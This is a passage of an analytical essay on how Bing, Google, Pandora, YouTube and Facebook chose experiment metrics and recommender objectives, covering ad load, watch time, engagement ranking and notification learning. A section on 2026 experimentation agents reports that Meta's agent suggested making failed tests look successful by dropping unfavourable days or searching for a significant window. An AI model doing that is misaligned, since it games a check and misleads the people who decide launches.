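In one test, advertisers could add extra links to their ads. Revenue rose but engagement fell, probably because the ads took up more of the page. This version would have passed if revenue were the only criterion, but the team wanted to raise revenue per user without hurting engagement, so it reduced the average number of ads per query until users were no worse off. The feature still earned tens of millions of dollars a year.

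### The fault that raised revenue

A bug in another Bing test gave users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by over 10% and revenue per user by over 30%. People had to search again to find what they wanted, and they clicked more ads because the ads now looked good next to the results. Revenue per query must have risen by about 18% (1.30 divided by 1.10).

Two of the top long-term goals of Bing's executives were its share of all search queries and its revenue per search. By those measures the bug was a triumph. As Kohavi and colleagues point out, if they were the right measures for a test, Microsoft should have made its results worse on purpose. To find a better one, they broke the number of queries into three factors:

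queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. An experiment can't measure the first factor, because the experimenters decide how many users go into each group. The other two can move in opposite directions when the service gets worse, as in this invented example:

| | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Queries per user |
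|---|---|---|---|
| Normal results | 10 | 2.00 | 20.0 |
| Poor results, during a two-week test | 9.8 | 2.25 | 22.1 |
| Poor results, a year later | 8 | 2.25 | 18.0 |

With these numbers, total queries would fall only if sessions fell by more than 11%. If success were measured by queries, a change that annoyed users would still pass the test as long as most of them kept coming back.

Microsoft made sessions per user a key part of the criterion for judging Bing experiments, reasoning that satisfied people return more often. Fewer queries per session counts as an improvement only if users finish what they came to do, since people who give up also stop searching.

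At Bing, running a test for longer barely improved the estimate of sessions per user. A longer test brings in more users, which normally narrows the confidence interval. But the interval widens when users differ more relative to their average, and the gap between frequent and occasional visitors grows as the weeks pass. Over 31 days the two effects nearly cancelled out, so the only way to get a more precise estimate was to put more users into the test at once.

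Kohavi and colleagues saw little value in extending a test that was clearly negative after a couple of weeks. They found no experiment in which a significant effect had become significant in the opposite direction because users adjusted to a new feature. But they did find that users affected by a different bug had still not fully returned to their earlier levels three months later.

### Ads that users learn to ignore

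A change can also look good for two weeks and turn bad later if it affects two measures at different speeds. Suppose a results page shows two ads and users click each one 4% of the time, so 100 pages bring 8 clicks. Adding a third ad lowers the click rate to 3.5% but raises total clicks to 10.5. If users then learn to ignore ads and the rate drops to 2.5%, total clicks fall to 7.5, below the original 8.

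Google's search advertising team called this learning "ads blindness." It is hard to measure because a test that runs for months also picks up seasonal changes and other updates to the system. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe two solutions. The first is to show two groups of users different ads for about three months and then show both the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicking must come from what users learned earlier.

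That method gives no result until the treatment ends. In the second method, the team showed the new ads to a fresh random set of browsers each day, for that day only, and compared them with browsers that had been receiving the new ads all along. Both sets received the same ads on the same day, but only the long-running set had a history with them, so the team could track the learning as it happened.

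Across ten changes to Google's ads, users' willingness to click gradually rose or fell to a new level, depending on quality. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, attribute the shift to the relevance of the ads users had seen or clicked before and to the pages those ads led to. They built a model that predicted the long-term effect from short-term measures and used it as an overall evaluation criterion. In 2011 Google changed its ad auction to give more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the ad load on phones by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that both users and the business gained.

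Sahni and Zhang (2020), in *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?*, analysed an experiment on 3.3 million US users in which a search engine made ads less prominent for one group. At the margin, users preferred the version with more advertising. Ads on a search page can show people what they were looking for, which ads that interrupt a song seldom do.

### Twenty-one months at Pandora

The music service Pandora ran a much longer test, from June 2014 to April 2016, on almost 35 million listeners. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes nine groups, one for each combination of 3, 4 or 6 ad breaks an hour and an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break. These combinations should have produced loads of 3 to 12 ads an hour, but the actual range was 2.7 to 5.0, partly because advertisers didn't fill every slot and partly because the test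 covered only the mobile app.

Each extra ad per hour on Pandora reduced listening in the experiment's final month by 2.08%. The effect took 12 to 15 months to level off, so a test of a month or two could have understated it by a factor of three. About 40% of the lost listening came from people who no longer used Pandora that month, 42% from people who used it on fewer days, and 18% from less listening on the days people did use it. This supports Bing's preference for counting return visits, because measuring only what happens within a visit would have missed most of the loss.

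The loss was still small compared with the extra advertising. The group with the highest ad load heard 38% more ads per hour than the control group and listened 2.9% less, so it heard about 34% more ads in total. More of its members also bought ad-free subscriptions. The long test therefore showed a larger loss than a short one would have, but this doesn't show that Pandora was playing too many ads. Pandora let the researchers publish on the understanding that they would not discuss what the company should do.

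In a later Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users over 18 months, listening also took over a year to settle. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, which analyzed the experiment, used machine learning to estimate how different people respond to ad load. Goli and colleagues report that moving ads from some listeners to others could raise subscription profits without lowering advertising profits, but might leave listeners worse off. Setting the load for each person would let software make a choice that Pandora had previously made once for everyone.

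### What testing does to managers' judgment

Experiments may stop managers from simply launching their favourite ideas, provided the managers want to know the answer. The failure rates at Microsoft support this view. eBay ran a large experiment on search ads for its own brand name and published its finding that the ads brought in very little. Rao and Simonov estimate that only 11% of firms in a similar position then stopped buying such ads. Firms also didn't start experimenting more, and how well a firm's ads worked did not predict whether it kept advertising. Someone whose job is to buy ads gains little from learning that they don't work, and Rao and Simonov discuss how conflicts of interest inside firms could produce this pattern.

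On a less flattering view, testing shifts decisions towards whatever a firm can measure in two weeks. The ad-load studies support this more directly, since short tests at Google and Pandora would have understated how much users react to ads. At Bing, people caught the fault because the search results were obviously bad. Bing might well have released a subtler change to all users if it had the same effect on queries and revenue.

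Firms can correct for slow effects if they are willing to wait. Facebook runs thousands of tests a day and keeps a group of users out of all of them to measure the combined effect over time. Collis used such a group for the nine-year study in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. But waiting is expensive, and it doesn't help with harms that the test criterion leaves out, such as the flattery that an OpenAI test of ChatGPT did not penalize in 2025.

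### What rivalry contributed

Bing, the challenger in search, and Google, the dominant firm, both adopted mass testing, so competitive pressure can't have been necessary for it. By 2019, Microsoft's internal testing system, the ExP Platform, also served Office, Windows and Xbox, none of which depends mainly on advertising. Any firm with millions of users can run such tests cheaply and learn from them.

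Competition is easier to see in Bing's choice of metrics. Query share is by definition a comparison with other search engines. Kohavi and colleagues also rejected short-term revenue as a measure because customers given bad results "will prefer the competition over time," so competition gave Bing a reason to treat users better. Competition isn't needed to explain Google's cut in mobile ads, since Google loses money when users learn to ignore ads, even if they never try another search engine.

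Competition also affects which changes pass the test. A launch rule that counts sessions gives a session the same credit whether the user would otherwise have been using a rival's service or sleeping. The test also measures a change before rivals respond to it. In the earlier example of a trap, a firm gains by moving first, but all firms lose once its rivals follow. Even a test that captured every effect on profit would show only the first mover's gain, so every firm would launch. This would happen even if no manager thought about competitors, and a longer test or a holdout group would reveal the problem only if rivals responded while it ran.

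### Experiments run by AI agents

In all these cases, people came up with the changes. Since 2026, several platforms have described language-model agents that do part of this work, and these agents have very different amounts of freedom.

Meta's agent has the least freedom. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that retrieves and diagnoses results but leaves launch decisions to people. Ordinary code calculates every number in its reports. Fetching and analysing results made up 45% of requests, although the team had imagined automated decisions.

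Even this agent weakened a check on bad launches. In some sessions it recommended ways to make a failed test look successful, such as dropping the days with unfavourable readings. Some users asked for this, including one who requested any seven-day period in which the result was significant. If a change has no effect, twenty independent looks at it have a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" result, and each look takes very little effort with the agent. Meta now audits sessions for this kind of search for significance.

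The Chinese video platform Kuaishou went further by using an agent that designs ways of recommending products, tests them on 10% of live traffic and revises them after each result (Jiang, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *A/B Agent*). Human experts can block changes that put the system at risk, but they do not judge the benefits. The agent raised the value of sales by 4.8% after five versions in eight days, while human experts raised it by 2.7% in 14 days. However, the intervals are wide (2.4 to 7.3 for the agent and −0.2 to 5.6 for the experts). If the two tests were independent, the agent's advantage could be anywhere from about −1.6 to +5.9 percentage points. The winning version's tuning round lasted two days, which is far too short to detect anything like the slow loss of listeners at Pandora.

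YouTube's agents can also change what the recommendation system is trained to optimize. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents. One writes changes to the model's code and checks them on past data. The other picks candidates for live tests and stops unpromising tests. Together they run on the order of 100 experiments a week, compared with between one and ten when people did the work. Engineers supply the initial idea and review the final results.

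One of the agents' successful changes rewrote the reward, the score that the ranking model learns to maximize. The agent searched user logs for signs of lasting engagement and added a signal of whether someone is actively engaging with the site. This raised a YouTube-wide business measure by 0.05% (interval 0.02% to 0.08%). Wang and colleagues say the agent can "redefine the business logic of success," but people still choose the business measures used to judge whether a new reward is better. They justify the system by its speed and the engineering time it saves, which would appeal to a platform with or without rivals.

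## YouTube: from counting clicks to reinforcement learning

People at YouTube rewrote the recommender's reward by hand long before the company had agents that could do it. In 2011 the reward was clicks. Engineers at the site, which Google had bought in 2006, applied machine learning to recommendations to maximize video views, and views rose sharply.

Viewers were often no better off. Cristos Goodrow, who took charge of search and recommendations that year, described a typical case in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015). Someone looking for footage of a fight clicks on a thumbnail of a punch, but the video shows a man in his living room talking about the fight. The viewer tries one video after another, and each click counts as a success even though the video disappoints. Bing's bug had raised queries in much the same way, but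 by accident, whereas YouTube's engineers had designed the recommender to increase clicks.

Some uploaders exploited the fault. WNYC Studios interviewed Goodrow about the "Reply Girls," who gamed the recommendations by posting replies to popular videos and choosing thumbnails to draw clicks.

### Watch time

In September 2011 Goodrow sent YouTube's leaders an email headed "Watch time, and only watch time." Wojcicki and Goodrow describe the argument that followed in *Stretch*, a chapter of John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters* (2018). In their example, a user asks how to tie a bow tie. One video teaches it in a minute. Another is ten minutes long and very funny, but may not teach the viewer how to do it. Colleagues from Google Search would have ranked the short video first. Goodrow wanted the long one first because he thought people would be happier watching seven minutes of it than all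 of the short one. This was an assumption about viewers, and someone who needed to tie a bow tie in a hurry would disagree with it.

Goodrow won, and the new recommender went live on March 15, 2012. Views immediately fell by about 20% while total watch time rose, so the average view must have become more than 25% longer (1 / 0.8 = 1.25). YouTube expected to lose money at first because it ran ads only before videos, so fewer views meant fewer ads. Later that year, YouTube began ranking search results by watch time too.

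Guillaume Chaslot, who worked on YouTube's recommender in 2010 and 2011, recalls in WIRED's *The Toxic Potential of YouTube's Feedback Loop* that one of his main tasks was to increase the time people spent on the site. In 2012, YouTube changed the recommender's score to match that aim. In an August post that year, it explained that it now favored videos that increased viewing "not only on the next view, but also successive views thereafter."

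### A billion hours a day

That November YouTube set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. This was ten times the level at the time and required growth of about 78% a year. Managers told employees that the target mattered more than any other measure, including revenue, according to The Information. Goodrow recalls that from then on the company never did anything without measuring the effect on watch time. YouTube reached the billion in October 2016.

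None of these first-hand accounts cites a rival platform as the reason for the switch or for the target of a billion hours a day. They compare YouTube with television instead. YouTube's August 2012 post compared its 4 billion hours a month with the several hours a day that an average household spent watching TV, and a billion hours a day would still be less than 20% of the world's television viewing. Taking viewing time from television is what economists call business stealing, but YouTube was hardly at risk of losing its users to television.

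Facebook became a serious competitor in video only later. Fortune (2014) reported that Facebook had a billion video views a day, compared with the 4 billion YouTube had reported in 2012. Susan Wojcicki, who became YouTube's chief executive in 2014, said in an interview covered by Fortune (2018) that she wasn't that focused on what Facebook was doing. Executives often say this, and most of these accounts are recollections, but the timing supports them. YouTube was already the market leader in 2012, and longer viewing would eventually bring it more ads whether or not it had rivals.

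### Predicting minutes

Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin of Google described the next recommender in 2016, and del Río (2016) summarizes it in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*. It used two neural networks. The first, the candidate generator, cut millions of videos down to a few hundred that might suit the user. The second ranked those by how many minutes the user was expected to watch.

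To get minutes out of a model built to predict clicks, Covington and colleagues gave each clicked example a weight equal to its watch time, and each ignored example a weight of one. Suppose YouTube shows two videos 1,000 times each:

| | Clicks | Minutes per click | Click rate | Weighted odds | True minutes per showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading thumbnail | 100 | 1 | 10% | 100 / 900 = 0.11 | 0.10 |
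| Honest thumbnail | 50 | 6 | 5% | 300 / 950 = 0.32 | 0.30 |

A click predictor ranks the misleading video above the honest one. The weighted model closely estimates the actual minutes watched, so it ranks the honest video higher. The ranker still required a lot of human work. According to a passage quoted in *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), it used hundreds of features, and engineers spent considerable effort building them.

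Outsiders could see that YouTube's recommendations favored longer videos. Pew Research Center (2018) started from a random video on a popular channel and followed four randomly chosen recommendations in a row. It did this 174,117 times and found that the recommendations led to progressively longer and more popular videos. By then, recommendations drove about 70% of viewing, according to Quartz.

### Learning from what happens next

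Covington and colleagues' ranker credited a video only with the time people spent watching that video. If someone liked the first episode of a series and watched three more, the first episode got no credit for the other three. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a YouTube candidate generator that could give the first episode credit for that later viewing.

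It keeps a running summary of what the user has watched, a list of numbers called the state, *s*. A policy then turns the state into a probability for each of several million videos:

π(a | s) = exp(s · v_a) / Σ_b exp(s · v_b)

Here v_a is a list of numbers that the system has learned for video *a*, and a video whose numbers line up with the user's gets a high probability. A recommendation that the user ignores earns nothing. One that the user clicks earns a reward based on what the user does, and the system adds up the rewards over the next 4 to 10 hours into a total, R. Training then adjusts the policy in proportion to

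[π(a | s) / β(a | s)] × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

The last term is the direction that makes the system more likely to recommend the video in future, so videos followed by a lot of viewing are recommended more often.

The fraction at the front corrects for a bias in the data. The system learns from logs of what earlier recommenders showed, and β is its estimate of how likely they were to show that video. Chen and colleagues simulated ten items worth 1 to 10 points, with an old recommender that favored the worst items. Without the correction, their formula gives the best item a probability of only about 4.5%, because the old recommender rarely showed it. With the correction, the policy learns to choose the best item. When β is tiny, the fraction can give a single chance click enormous weight, so the engineers capped it at about 20. Raising the cap to about 148 reduced viewing time by 0.52%.

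YouTube also shows a page of videos at once, so there is no point in making one of them near-certain at the expense of the others. A second correction multiplies the adjustment by K(1 − π)^(K−1), where K is the number of videos drawn from the policy and π is a video's chance of being picked on each draw. With K at 16, the multiplier is about 16 when π is near zero, 3.3 at 10%, and 0.08 at 30%. At 30%, the video is almost sure to be somewhere on the page, so training pushes up other videos instead.

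All this lets the system make choices that a predictor of the next click could not. For example, 15% of users might click a one-off clip, while 10% might click the first episode of a series. Each lasts five minutes. People who watch the clip go on to watch another 10 minutes of video that evening, while people who watch the episode go on to watch another 40.

| | Chance of a click | Minutes from this video | Minutes over the evening |
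|---|---|---|---|
| One-off clip | **15%** | **0.75** | 0.15 × 15 = 2.25 |
| First episode | 10% | 0.50 | 0.10 × 45 = **4.50** |

A system that predicts clicks or watch time recommends the clip, while one that counts viewing over the whole evening recommends the episode. The whole-evening system also draws some recommendations at random from the more likely candidates, partly to collect data on how people react.

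The live tests lasted several days each:

| Change tested | Viewing time | Videos viewed |
|---|---|---|
| Training on data from random draws | +0.07% | Not given |
| Correcting for what earlier recommenders showed | No significant change | +0.53% |
| Correcting for a page of several videos | +0.85% | −0.16% |

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the gains cannot be added together, because each improvement became part of the system that the next one had to beat. A more serious limit is that both systems in every test used the same reward. No test compared the reinforcement learner with an ordinary predictor, or a 10-hour horizon with a shorter one. The 0.85% measures the effect of a better correction, and nobody can tell from these results how much YouTube gained by looking further ahead.

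The new freedom was also limited. This system was one of many candidate generators, and a separate model ranked their suggestions before users saw them. It considered only outcomes within the same day, so a slow loss of users like the one at Pandora would not have counted against it. Later work has mostly tried to make the learning over sequences more exact. For example, Chen and colleagues corrected only for the current choice, while *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) corrects for several choices in a row.

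### Surveys and borderline videos

By 2017 YouTube was asking viewers to rate videos they had watched. Goodrow explained in a 2021 post for YouTube that only time spent on videos that get four or five stars counts as "valued watchtime," and that because most people never fill in a survey, a model predicts the ratings they would have given.

The company also began to overrule its own engagement scores. In 2015 it acted against tabloid-style videos, such as one with a thumbnail of a baby in a pot on a stove. Watch time was down by half a percent three weeks later, but after about three months it was higher than before. A company that relied on a three-week test would have reversed the change.

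YouTube was slower to act on misinformation. Bloomberg reported in 2019 that executives had been unable or unwilling to heed internal warnings about extreme and misleading videos because they were too focused on viewing time. A former engineer said that YouTube rejected a plan in 2016 to stop recommending videos that came close to breaking its rules. YouTube adopted a similar plan in January 2019. Human raters judge whether a video is inaccurate, deceptive or potentially harmful, a model extends their judgments to the whole site, and the recommender demotes videos the model classes as "borderline."

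According to Goodrow, US viewers then spent 70% less time on borderline videos that YouTube had recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. By 2021 recommendations of such videos accounted for well under 1% of consumption, and YouTube aimed to bring them below 0.5% of all views. Goodrow gave no starting level, and YouTube itself decides what is borderline.

An outside audit found a smaller effect. Marc Faddoul, Chaslot and Hany Farid tracked the recommendations that followed videos from more than a thousand news and information channels. They reported in 2020 that conspiracy videos had become about 40% less common since the announcement, after a larger initial drop. They counted recommendations made without a personal viewing history, whereas YouTube measured viewing time, so both figures could be right. In *The YouTube Apparatus*, Munger attributes radicalization mainly to feedback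 between audiences and the creators who cater to them. If that is correct, demoting videos addresses only part of the problem.

Whether these measures narrowed the recommender's scope depends on the measure.

| Measure | Part of the scope affected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Barring racy and violent videos from recommendations (2011) | Action space | Fewer videos to choose from |
| Adding survey ratings | Objective and data | A different score and more data |
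| Demoting borderline videos (2019) | Objective, with human ratings | A lower score for some videos |
| Letting viewers pause or delete their history | Data | Less data on those who do |
| View timers and prompts to take a break | None | The same recommendations, with interruptions |

The surveys changed only the score, and formally so did the 2019 rule, since a demoted video stays on the site and could still be recommended. But no amount of watch time changes a rater's judgment that a video is false, and a large enough penalty amounts to a ban. So the rule did limit the recommender, but only for a small part of the catalogue, and YouTube did not change the recommender's horizon or most of its data. Goodrow's stated reasons involved the public, the press, policymakers, and advertisers who didn't want to appear beside such videos, but not competing platforms.

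Viewers can limit what YouTube recommends if they use the right control. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) tested this with automated accounts that watched many videos on one topic and then tried to remove that topic from their recommendations. Clicking "Not interested" removed 88% of the unwanted recommendations from the homepage on average, but it had little effect on the suggestions beside a video.

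In February 2026 a lawyer in Los Angeles questioned Goodrow about the billion-hour target during a trial over whether YouTube and Meta had harmed a young user's mental health. "YouTube is not designed to maximise time," Goodrow replied, according to The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026). His answer is hard to reconcile with the 2011 email, though the reward had changed a good deal since then.

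### A language model that names videos

YouTube's newer recommenders use the kind of language model behind chatbots. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Google's Gemini model that recommends videos by generating codes that identify them. Each video gets a short string of codes based on its content, and videos that people tend to watch together get similar strings. The researchers added these codes to Gemini's vocabulary and trained the model on viewing histories and video descriptions. The model uses roughly the last 100 videos someone watched to generate strings for what to show next, and YouTube looks up the matches among its billions of videos. Fewer than 5% of the generated strings match no video.

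In live tests, YouTube added the model's suggestions to the pool of candidates and compared the result with adding the same number from its best existing model. The click rate on the recommendation panel rose by 0.76% for ordinary videos and 4.96% for Shorts, YouTube's rival to TikTok and Reels. Satisfaction rose by 0.06% and 0.39% respectively. The model's suggestions were also more varied, with 13 times as many different Shorts making up 95% of what it showed.

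The paper doesn't report total watch time. When the new model suggested ordinary videos, people watched for 28% less time per view than with the older model's suggestions, but got 32% further through each video. The videos must have been much shorter, perhaps a little over half as long. Goodrow, who once argued for the ten-minute bow-tie video, co-wrote the paper.

PLUM improves on earlier recommenders more in capability than in freedom. It still picks from videos that people have uploaded, and its training formula is simpler than Chen and colleagues'. It learns to predict clicked videos, favoring those that score well on a reward written by engineers, with no fraction to correct for what earlier recommenders showed. The 2026 agents that rewrite a ranking model's reward have more freedom, because they change the objective. He and colleagues mention that other companies have built similar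 recommenders, including Kuaishou's OneRec, but they say they built PLUM because larger neural networks had worked so well for language.

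## Facebook: feed ranking and notifications

Facebook's 2018 switch was similar to YouTube's switch to watch time but is much better documented. Most of what outsiders know about YouTube's switch comes from the people who pushed for it. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave thousands of pages of the company's internal documents to The Wall Street Journal and US authorities in 2021, and an antitrust trial in 2025 added emails, slide decks and sworn testimony.

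### Points for conversation

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook's News Feed would favor posts that got friends and family to interact. Mosseri (2018), the head of News Feed, explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* that ranking already took account of how many people commented on or shared a post, and would now also prioritize posts likely to start conversations. Zuckerberg publicly gave well-being as the reason, citing research that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with each other, and he expected time spent on Facebook to fall.

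Staff had another reason for the plan. Comments, likes and reshares had dropped through 2017, and ordinary posts with a paragraph and a photo had been declining for years. In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) of the Wall Street Journal report a fear inside the company that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. According to Metz of CNN Business, the company came up with the plan that December, weeks before announcing it. The two reasons are compatible because, as one employee said in a training video, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

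But nobody at Facebook had established why people were interacting less. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that the teams "never really figured out why metrics declined," though they suspected that professional video was crowding out friends' posts. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which decided the antitrust case in Meta's favor, attributes the long fall in public posting to several causes: people had moved to group chats, their lists of Facebook friends were out of date, and broadcasting one's life to hundreds of acquaintances had gone out of fashion. If that is right, a new ranking formula could increase comments on the remaining posts but do little to make people post publicly again.

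The formula scored "meaningful social interactions," or MSI. A like earned one point. A reaction emoji, a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of the leaked documents, lists comments at 15 to 30 points, depending on length.

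These weights count hostile and friendly comments equally. A post that 20% of viewers like and 0.5% comment on at length is worth 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35 points per viewer, while a post that only 5% like but 3% argue about in long comments is worth 0.05 + 0.90 = 0.95.

Facebook also counted what other people were likely to do later, which staff called downstream MSI. Suppose a reader has a 2% chance of resharing a post, and a reshare would lead to ten long comments among her friends. If those comments count in full, at 30 points each, they add 0.02 × 10 × 30 = 6 points to the post's score, far more than her own likely actions would add. The post would therefore rank high in her feed largely because of how other people might react.

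The 2018 change gave the ranking system a different objective, and downstream MSI (meaningful social interactions) extended its time horizon beyond the reader's own reaction. The system still ranked existing posts, and people still chose the weights.

### What staff found

Facebook's change to its feed ranking worked by the company's own standards. In tests in August 2018, the decline in comments slowed, and the number of people using Facebook each day mostly improved. Time spent fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted.

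The evidence on well-being is less favorable. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) collects results from the internal documents. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between those with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. In another test, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. Yet when data scientists repeatedly surveyed users that summer, many felt that their feeds had gotten worse. These findings can all be true, because people comparing their feed with last year's will notice everything that has changed, while a comparison with a holdout group isolates the effect of the ranking.

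The first complaints about divisive posts came from outside Facebook. In the fall of 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed a Facebook official about a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying." It had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's posts about self-care and animals did poorly. Peretti's staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform."

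Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from politicians. In an April 2019 report, they described a Polish party whose social media team estimated that the new algorithm had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80%. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and parties in Taiwan and India also complained. Other staff found misinformation, toxicity and violent content to be "inordinately prevalent among reshares."

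These findings vary in strength. The reshare finding is a correlation, but it gives good reason to expect that a formula rewarding reshares will spread more of this material. The political parties and BuzzFeed had a stake in the ranking, and BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018. But they were describing changes in what they chose to post, which A/B tests tend to miss. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages. That count starts with the clashes over Catalonia in the fall of 2017, before the ranking change, so it is weak evidence of MSI's effects.

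Nobody has measured how much angrier Facebook's Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI) ranking made political debate, and removing engagement ranking would not simply undo the damage. Cunningham and colleagues note that when researchers gave some Facebook users a chronological feed in 2020, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70%. Facebook's normal ranking penalized low-quality posts as well as rewarding engagement.

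Facebook spokesman Andy Stone said in response to the Journal's report, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." Staff had made a narrower claim, that the formula rewarded outrage and that publishers and political parties had responded to it. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to conceding this when he said that people will find ways to exploit any optimization and that Facebook had a team to limit the harm. Another spokesman, Drew Pusateri, quoted by Canal Meio, said that the company had tested several versions of the formula before launch and kept refining it.

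Facebook's formula gave five points to every emoji reaction other than a like. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* complained that a Washington Post headline about the documents misleadingly described this as "five points for anger." The Cato Institute pointed out that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry." Across Facebook as a whole, the extra weight therefore mostly promoted posts that people loved. It could still favor anger on particular pages. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report in which "angry" dominated the reactions on many pages, Fox News above all.

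### Fixes that cost too much, and some that didn't

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed slowing the spread of "deep reshares," which reach people who are neither friends nor followers of the original poster. Facebook later tested reducing the role of downstream MSI for posts about civics and health. Early tests showed that this cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change in the spring of 2020. An internal plan, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, set out a month-long test of removing a downstream component and adding two limits on resharing. The plan covered most of the countries that Facebook considered most at risk of violence, but not the United States, and reserved the measures for crises.

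Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, asked Zuckerberg in April 2020 to extend the downstream change to other kinds of post. She told colleagues that he was open to a test, but that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

That condition is stricter than it sounds. MSI was meant to be a proxy for the quality of the time people spent on Facebook, but a thousand angry comments on a false post all count towards it, so a fix that stops the post from spreading lowers the score. The more of Facebook's MSI came from such posts, the more any fix would lower it.

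Facebook adopted some fixes because they did little to reduce engagement. It eventually cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, after which users saw less misinformation and were no less active, according to Nieman Lab's account of the Post's reporting. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook ranked political posts partly by whether a model predicted that users would call them "worth your time," and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

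In 2021, after the January 6 riot at the Capitol, Facebook went further with political posts and stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank them. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement now outweighed the benefits. The change was close to what Stepanov's team had wanted more than a year earlier, but it applied only to political posts.

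In the internal document *Political Influences on Content Policy*, a Facebook employee claimed that the communications and public policy teams also often blocked changes that could harm powerful politicians. This is only one employee's account, but it is a reason not to attribute every refusal to MSI. Stepanov's memo does give MSI as the reason for the 2020 refusal.

### When to send a notification

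A learning system has far fewer options with notifications than with feed ranking. For each possible notification, such as "a friend commented on your photo," Facebook either sends it or doesn't. The company previously predicted how likely a person was to click and how likely a meaningful interaction was to follow, combined the two predictions into a score, and sent the notification if the score was high enough.

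This method tends to favor people who would have opened the app anyway. They click often, but the notification adds little. Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018), in *Horizon*, describe a replacement for some notifications that used reinforcement learning:

- The state is a set of facts about the person and the candidate notification.
- The actions are to send or to drop.
- The reward is a weighted sum of later interactions and activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification sent.

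A neural network learns a value Q for each action, which estimates the total reward from that point on. In the standard method,

Q(s, a) = r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where *r* is the immediate reward, s′ is the person's state when the next candidate arrives, the maximum is over the two actions available then, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The system then compares the two values. It puts the difference Q(send) − Q(drop) through a function that squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1, and sends the notification if the result reaches a threshold.

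Suppose a heavy user has a Q of 5.1 for sending a notification and 5.0 for dropping it, while an occasional user has 1.2 and 0.6. The differences of 0.1 and 0.6 become 0.52 and 0.65. With a threshold of 0.6, only the occasional user gets the notification, even if the heavy user is three times as likely to click.

In a live test, the new policy at first performed as well as the old one, then outperformed it as it retrained each day on the results of its own decisions. Gauci and colleagues report a significant improvement in activity and meaningful interactions but do not say how large it was. A similar system for people who manage Facebook pages, trained on several weeks of data, increased their activity without lowering the click rate, which earlier models had failed to do.

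The notification system had limited freedom. An automatic controller kept adjusting the threshold so that the policy sent and dropped notifications in about the same proportions as its predecessor. In effect, the learner chose which notifications to send, while the old system still determined how many. Engineers also controlled the objective. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Horizon stores raw measurements rather than a reward, and engineers supply the weights each time they train a model.

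### Sending fewer

Facebook later tested sending fewer notifications. For more than a year, it sent one group of users only the notifications it considered relevant. These users spent less time on Facebook at first, but after a year they spent more time there than the control group. Meta's analytics team described the result in a 2022 post, "Notifications: why less is more," and *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it.

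Perhaps people pay more attention to notifications when most of them are worth opening, just as Google's users paid more attention to ads when the ads were better. Whatever the reason, a learner like Horizon's would have had trouble discovering the benefit by itself, and someone had to decide to run the experiment for a year. If the learner's discount factor, γ, works out at 0.95 a day, a visit 300 days from now counts for about one five-millionth of a visit today.

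Instagram found that it could cut notification volume without waiting so long. Meta (2022) describes a model that estimates how much difference a notification will make, the same idea as comparing the two Q-values. With this model, Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications than it did with a click predictor, and engagement did not decline. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) reports that making notifications more varied reduced their volume again and raised engagement rates. A rate can rise just because the least interesting notifications are gone, so the higher rates don't show that people used Instagram more.

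According to internal Meta documents from 2022, cited in a Massachusetts lawsuit, young users rarely changed their settings and described the notification controls as overwhelming. Although users can reduce the number of notifications, most receive as many as the company chooses to send.

### Which restraint pays

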